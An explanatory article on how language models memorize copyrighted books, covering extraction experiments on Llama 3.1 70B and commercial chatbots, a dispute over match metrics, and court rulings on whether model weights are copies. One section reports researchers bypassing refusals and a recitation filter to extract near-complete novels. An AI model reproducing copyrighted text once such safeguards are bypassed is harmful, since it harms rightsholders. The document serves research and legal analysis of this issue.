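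The model produced a near-exact copy of the 304-page novel. The output scored 0.992 against the copy in Books3, on a scale where 1 means a word-for-word match. The researchers needed nine tries to find a setup that worked. Their software inserted the chapter headings, because the model tended to stop at the end of each chapter.

Some of the remaining differences are between editions. The Books3 copy has British spellings such as "Mum" where the model wrote "Mom". One line about Sirius Black's motorcycle seemed invented until the researchers found it in editions printed before 2004. Llama must therefore have memorized at least some of the text from another source. Even recovering an entire book does not show which copy a developer used.

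The researchers chose *Harry Potter* because their earlier measurements showed that the model had memorized all of it. They had less success with other texts. The same script reproduced about 68% of Coates's essay "The Case for Reparations", or some 10,000 words, from its first sentence. The essay appears in *We Were Eight Years in Power*, one of the books at issue in *Kadrey v. Meta*, where the judge noted that neither side had presented evidence of substantial extraction. Given the first paragraph of *Sandman Slim*, the model wrote a different story about the same hero and then began repeating the prompt. Giving it the first two pages did not help.

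### Gemini, Grok and other commercial models

The version of Llama 3.1 70B in these experiments continues whatever text it receives. Companies instead train commercial chatbots to hold conversations, and often add safeguards like OpenAI's refusals and filters. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested whether they could still extract whole books from four commercial models, and reported the results in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026).

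The researchers gave each model the opening of a book, typically a sentence or two, and asked it to continue word for word. If the answer was close enough to the original, they kept asking for more without supplying any more of the book's text. They then counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the book's order. They set the minimum at nearly three times the usual length to compensate for not knowing the models' training data.

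Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 complied with the plain request. Gemini reproduced 76.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* for $2.44, and Grok reproduced 70.3% for $8.16. Their longest near-exact passages were 9,070 and 6,337 words long. Google's filter against reciting copyrighted text stopped some early runs until the researchers adjusted their approach. The other two models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, refused until the researchers bypassed their safeguards. Claude then produced 95.8% of the book, and GPT-4.1 produced 4.0%.

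The figure for GPT-4.1 is low partly because the model began refusing again at the end of the first chapter. Ahmed and colleagues extracted more from it in further runs that used more of the books' own text as prompts. The four results can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each one and mostly reported the run that recovered the most text.

*Harry Potter* was an exception here too. The researchers tried 13 books, most of which they chose because Llama 3.1 70B had memorized them heavily, and most experiments still recovered 10% or less of the book. But even the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 reproduced is about 3,700 words. As a negative control, they used a novel published on July 31, 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs. None of the models could continue even its opening correctly.

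Ahmed and colleagues told the companies about the results in September 2025. Three months later, their procedure still worked on some of the systems. The companies have since released newer models, but as of early December 2026 there is no known published test of whole-book extraction from those models.

### The dispute over five-word matches

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) reported higher figures, for many more books, in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. They gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1 further training, then reported recovering up to 85–90% of copyrighted books from them. For each passage of a book, they prompted the model with a detailed summary and collected 100 outputs. The percentage is the share of the book's words that fell inside a matching run of five or more words in any of the outputs.

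Cooper, who co-wrote the studies of Llama and of the four commercial models, published a critique in September 2026, after current and prospective plaintiffs asked about citing the result in court. Cooper's main objection is that five words are too few. A phrase such as "two cups on the table" could appear in any novel, and 100 outputs per passage give a model many chances to produce one. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, Liu and colleagues reported coverage of 20–51% even though no output reproduced more than 20 consecutive words of its target passage.

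Cooper also suspects that some matches come from the prompt. The summary in the prompt contains the names and events of the passage, and often some of its exact phrases. Liu and colleagues discounted any run of five or more words that also appeared in the summary, but a model could still assemble a matching sentence from words scattered through the summary. They did not test books published after the models' training, which would have shown how high the score can go without memorization. That score may be well above zero, because one version of GPT-4o scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale* in a comparison they described as showing almost no extraction.

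Cooper accepts the longest matches as genuine. The longest match in a single output is more than 460 words long, and neither chance nor summarizing could plausibly produce it.

The current version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* breaks the marked words down by the length of the run they belong to. In the cross-author tests, the further training included no books by the author under test:

| Length of matching run | Cross-author tests | Same-author tests |
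|---|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 76.6% | 89.8% |
| 10–19 words | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| 20–49 words | 6.1% | 1.8% |
| 50 words or more | 5.6% | 1.7% |

Average coverage in the cross-author tests was 48.5%. Runs of 50 words or more therefore make up roughly 3% of a typical book, and the share that meets the 37-word minimum cannot be much above 6%. The share is much higher for a few books. In GPT-4o's outputs, runs of at least 50 words cover 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 43.6% each of *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*.

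Liu and colleagues now also report the scores that arise by chance. Comparing two unrelated books gave an average of 0.9%, and comparing a book with a model's outputs for an unrelated book gave 11.1%. Coincidence therefore explains part of the average coverage, but probably not most of it. These comparisons do not test for leakage from the prompt, because the summaries described a different book from the one scored.

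Other results in the study test leakage more directly. Before its further training, GPT-4o averaged only 7.4% on the same kind of summaries, so the summaries alone do not produce high scores. But Cooper suggests that the training may have made the models better at turning a summary back into novel-like prose. Liu and colleagues also found almost no correlation between how closely a summary overlapped with its passage and the length of the longest match. This is evidence about the long matches, which Cooper had already accepted, and doesn't settle where the short ones came from.

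Cooper makes a strong case against Liu and colleagues' argument that such outputs could substitute for the books. The matches come from many separate outputs and are mixed with text that is not in the book, so a reader would need the book itself to pick them out and put them in order. Cooper estimates that generating the GPT-4o outputs for all 81 books cost about $11,500, or about $140 a book.

Cooper has therefore shown that the 85–90% figure does not measure how much of a book was extracted by the field's usual standard. Liu and colleagues have shown that commercial models memorized long passages from many books, and most of at least one. We still don't know how many of the short matches reflect memorization. The obvious test would be to run the same procedure, including the summaries, on books published after the models were trained.

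## Whether a model contains copies of the works it has memorized

AI developers told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that their models hold statistics learned from the training data, not copies of it. If they are right, a developer may infringe copyright by collecting training data, or when its model outputs protected text, but not by possessing or distributing the model. If a model does contain copies of the works it has memorized, the file of weights is an unauthorized copy of those works, even if no user asks for them.

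### The statutory definition applied to weights

Section 101 of the US Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed by any method, and from which someone can perceive, reproduce or communicate the work, with or without a machine. A work is fixed if its embodiment is stable enough to allow this for more than a transitory period. A disk that holds a model's weights is a material object, and the weights do not change when someone uses the model, so the dispute is about whether the weights contain the work.

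Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model must contain copies of the works it has memorized, because when it outputs a long passage that the prompt did not contain, the text can only have come from the weights. They test this reasoning on a joke by the economist Tyler Cowen, who wrote that a toothpick also contains today's *New York Times*, if you measure it in the right units and translate the result into English. But you must already have the newspaper to choose those units, so the information comes from the person measuring, and a toothpick can "contain" any text. A model is different because only some texts can be extracted from it, however cleverly the user prompts it.

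Developers and some scholars object that a model's weights are unintelligible numbers and that nobody can identify which ones hold a given passage. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that a PDF file is also unreadable without a computer. The Supreme Court accepted a similar objection in 1908, when it held that player-piano rolls were not copies of the music because they were machine parts and not meant to be read by eye. Congress gave composers rights over such mechanical reproductions the next year, and the current definition of a copy covers works that only a machine can read.

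A better objection is that a model could be a mold rather than a copy. Section 503 lets courts impound infringing copies and, separately, molds, negatives and other articles used to make them. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that a photographic negative is both a copy and an article used to make copies, and that no court would let a seller escape liability by selling the negative instead of the print.

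The Copyright Office came close to their position in a May 2025 report. According to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026), the Office reasoned that weights are fixed in a tangible medium, so anything they contain is also a fixed copy. Lemley and Cooper add that the Office cited no case to support this.

Other scholars reject the idea that models contain copies. According to Lemley and Cooper, Aline Larroyed argues in *The Fallacy of the File* (2025) that memorization is a metaphor, that models do not store works as files, and that memorization is therefore irrelevant to copyright. This does not answer the point about PDFs, because the definition of a copy depends on what a machine can recover, not on how the data are arranged. Oren Bracha, a law professor, makes the more promising argument that copyright concerns copies that communicate a work to people.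 Lemley and Cooper sympathize with this as policy but doubt that it is American law, because courts have protected unpublished letters and have generally refused to require that a copy communicate anything.

Cooper and Grimmelmann think fair use is a better defense for a model than denying that it contains a copy, but they do not claim that models infringe copyright.

### Lemley and Cooper's functional test

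Lemley and Cooper find the statute less helpful. Under its literal wording, a work is fixed only when someone embodies it "by or under the authority of the author", so no unauthorized copy could infringe. Courts have ignored this flaw, but it makes the wording a poor guide to a new technology. Lemley and Cooper therefore look at how courts have treated programs whose output varies.

Video games are the closest precedent. Courts have protected a game's displays even though each player produces a different sequence, because the images come from stored material. *No Man's Sky* is a harder case because it generates planets when the player arrives. Lemley and Cooper expect a court would not treat those planets as already fixed in the game.

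They also compare how much a user must supply to get a work back. A file system needs only the file's name. Microsoft Word contains every letter of *Hamlet*, but the user has to type in the play. Language models fall between the two, and where a model falls depends on the book.

Suppose a model produces a memorized passage once in 1,000 tries. Lemley and Cooper argue that the other 999 outputs were not stored in the model, because its possible outputs outnumber the atoms in the observable universe and it cannot hold them all. If it composes those outputs on the spot, it probably composes the matching one on the spot too. They acknowledge the counterargument that the memorized passage may have a probability of one in 1,000 while each alternative has one in 100 million, and that this gap comes from the training data. They still tentatively conclude that courts will find a copy only where a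 work is easy to extract.

Lemley has represented the defendants in several of the lawsuits they discuss, including *Kadrey v. Meta* and *Bartz v. Anthropic*, and says he has no clients as of July 2026. But the test differs from the defendants' position, because it would make one of Meta's models a copy of *Harry Potter*.

### Harry Potter and Sandman Slim

Meta trained Llama 3.1 70B on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and the model reproduced nearly the entire novel when given its opening text. The weights meet the statutory definition of a copy, as Cooper and Grimmelmann read it, because they are stable and a machine can reproduce the work from them. They also pass the functional test, because a short prompt is enough and the same software returns the same text each time.

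Researchers extracted almost nothing from *Sandman Slim*, so on present evidence the weights are not a copy of that novel under either approach.

The approaches differ on text that a model produces only occasionally. Cooper and Grimmelmann consider one success in 1,000 tries enough to show that the model contains a copy, because coincidence could not explain it. Lemley and Cooper argue that a book that takes hundreds or thousands of attempts to extract is probably not in the model in the legal sense.

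Their test is hard to apply at this boundary. A continuation with a probability of only 0.1% may still be the most likely one, and software that searches for the most likely continuation can then return it on every run. Whether extraction is "straightforward" therefore depends on the software as well as the weights. Lemley and Cooper accept that better extraction methods will change the answer, so a file that courts treat as lawful today could later count as an infringing copy even if its weights stay the same. Cooper and Grimmelmann would say that the file had been a copy all along, just as the scrolls buried by Vesuvius were copies before scholars recently learned to read them.

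Lemley and Cooper dislike the result themselves. They would prefer a rule based on whether a model outputs infringing text, and suggest deleting the word "reproduced" from the definition so that only copies that reach people count. But they do not trust Congress to amend the Act without making it worse. Courts could achieve something similar by extending current law, either to treat memorized text like the temporary copies made during streaming or to dismiss a copy as trivial if nobody can practically reach it.

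### Why Munich and London disagreed

American courts have not decided whether a model contains copies of the works it has memorized, but courts in Munich and London reached opposite conclusions within a week of each other in November 2025.

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over lyrics by nine authors, including Herbert Grönemeyer. *Open AI must pay GEMA licence fee for ChatGPT* (Klos, 2025) reports that nobody disputed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics, so the case depended on whether its models had memorized them. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics verbatim in response to simple queries. The court concluded that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics in reproducible form and that this was itself a reproduction, separate from the one in the output. It held OpenAI, rather than users,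 responsible for the outputs because the prompts were so simple.

The Munich Regional Court upheld GEMA's claim against OpenAI for reproducing lyrics without authorisation. OpenAI could not rely on the European exception for text and data mining, which lets developers copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis. According to Meese (2025), the court applied the exception to preparing training data but not to training the model itself.

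In London, Getty Images sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. Tobitt (2025) reported for Press Gazette that during the trial Getty withdrew its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. That left a claim of secondary infringement, which covers importing or distributing an "infringing copy" made elsewhere. According to Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects of Gen AI*, Getty argued that under the statute a model could be an infringing copy without being or including a copy of its photographs, provided that making the model in Britain would have infringed. Getty did not argue that Stable Diffusion was or included such a copy. The judge accepted that an "article" can be intangible, but held that an infringing copy must be a copy, and found that Stable Diffusion had never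 stored Getty's works.

Much of the split comes from what each claimant tried to prove. GEMA showed the court that the model output its lyrics, while Getty did not contend that its photographs were inside the model. The works also differ, since song lyrics are short and appear on many websites, which makes them easy to memorize. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, said in 2022 that the company had squeezed 2 billion images into a file of 2 to 4 gigabytes. That is one or two bytes per image, less than a single full-color pixel normally takes, so the model cannot have memorized more than a tiny share of them. But researchers extracted an almost exact copy of a photograph of the evangelist Ann Graham Lotz from Stable Diffusion by prompting it with her name, and Cooper and Grimmelmann reproduce the result. The London ruling is therefore weak evidence about whether image models in general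 contain copies.

The courts also applied different laws. The EU directive on copyright covers reproduction "by any means and in any form, in whole or in part", and the Munich court applied it directly to the weights. The London court had to interpret a narrower British rule on imported articles. The courts may also disagree about what storage means. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, the London ruling is compatible with a model producing images nearly identical to its training images, on the view that weights only determine how the software responds to prompts. The Munich court treated the model's ability to regenerate the lyrics as evidence that it contained them. An English court with proof of extraction might agree, but the London court did not have to decide.

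### The appeals and the EU Court of Justice

The case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* reports that OpenAI's appeal is pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty's appeal reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026. No judgment is known as of early December. Getty still argues that an infringing copy need not be an actual copy, so the court could decide the appeal without considering whether weights can store a work.

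The Munich court chose not to refer its case to the EU Court of Justice, which could have settled the point for the whole Union. A Hungarian court did refer *Like Company v. Google*, in which a news publisher objects to how Google's chatbot answered users' questions about the publisher's articles. At the hearing, a judge asked Google's lawyers whether they acknowledged a risk of textual memorization. Hong reported for Courthouse News that they conceded it cannot be ruled out in statistical systems but said there was no evidence of it in this case.

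Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose advice does not bind the court, delivered his opinion on November 3, 2026. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026), he considers the questions about training hypothetical because nothing suggests that Google trained on the publisher's articles. He thinks training involves reproducing protected works, but warns that some of his views on the hypothetical matters, including the trained model itself, are provisional. He advises the judges to concentrate on how the chatbot uses retrieved articles. If they follow him, they will say little about memorization in their judgment.

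### What American judges have ruled so far

To show that a model contains a copy of a particular book, a plaintiff needs evidence about that book. Several American plaintiffs have made a different claim, that a model is a derivative work, meaning an adaptation, of everything it was trained on. Judges have mostly dismissed that claim, and Judge Vince Chhabria called it "nonsensical" in *Kadrey v. Meta*.

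In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, decided in June 2025, Judge William Alsup assumed, as the authors contended, that Anthropic's models retained compressed copies of their books. He did not decide whether a model is a copy. The authors did not allege that any infringing text had reached users, and Anthropic had installed software to prevent that. Alsup held that the training was fair use, and his ruling suggests that a copy inside a model might be lawful if its text does not reach users.

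Two days later, Chhabria also ruled for the developer in *Kadrey*. Meta's expert had used prompts designed to make Llama reproduce its training data and obtained no more than 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books. Later experiments on Llama 3.1 70B extracted far more from one of those books. The finding in *Kadrey* reflects the evidence before the judge, not a limit on what Llama has memorized.

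In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, Ross had trained a legal search tool on Thomson Reuters's summaries of court decisions. A Delaware judge ruled in 2025 that this was not fair use, mainly because Ross was building a competing product. The appeal to the Third Circuit was about whether the summaries are original enough for copyright and whether Ross's copying was fair use. Both questions matter for lawsuits over training, but neither is about whether a trained model contains copies. Ross's tool also found existing judicial opinions instead of generating text.

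### What follows if a model is a copy

A developer whose model is a copy can still argue fair use. Lemley and Cooper think the arguments that training is fair use mostly apply to the model too, when the memorized text stays latent and only helps the model write something new. The main difference is that the model is a commercial product, and the Supreme Court gave commercial purpose more weight in its 2023 ruling on Andy Warhol's portraits of Prince.

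Without such a defense, open-weight developers such as Meta have the most to lose. Every download would copy and distribute the memorized books again, and a company that saved the weights to its own server would also be making a copy. American statutory damages depend on the number of works, not downloads, so further downloads would not increase what Meta owed in statutory damages, but every downloader could become a defendant. Lemley and Cooper see no good policy reason to treat open-weight models more harshly.

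Courts could also order a model's destruction under section 503, as The New York Times requested in its complaint, but they do not have to. Lemley and Cooper think there are good reasons not to destroy a model over a small part of its contents. Removing only the memorized works might be more proportionate, but researchers do not know how to do it reliably, and attempts can damage the model in other ways.

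If a model contains copies, a rightsholder could sue in any country where the developer stores or distributes the weights, even if all the training happened abroad. The Munich order, for example, forbids OpenAI to store the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany. But offering a chatbot in a country does not necessarily bring the model there. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that only the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion enters Britain, while the web version runs on foreign servers. Even if Getty wins its appeal, Stability AI could probably avoid this kind of liability by offering only the web version. Rightsholders could still sue over a chatbot's output.

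Authors would find it harder to sue as a group. An American class action for damages normally requires that common questions outweigh individual ones. In *Bartz*, Alsup certified a class of rightsholders whose books Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries, because file lists could identify those books. No such list exists for memorization. The same Llama model memorized nearly all of one novel and almost none of another, and each new model would need its own tests. Checking about 0.1% of the books in Books3 on Llama models took Cooper and colleagues more than a year of processor time. A court could limit a class to books memorized beyond a chosen threshold, but someone would first have to test every candidate book, and the parties would still argue over how much of each book must be memorized.
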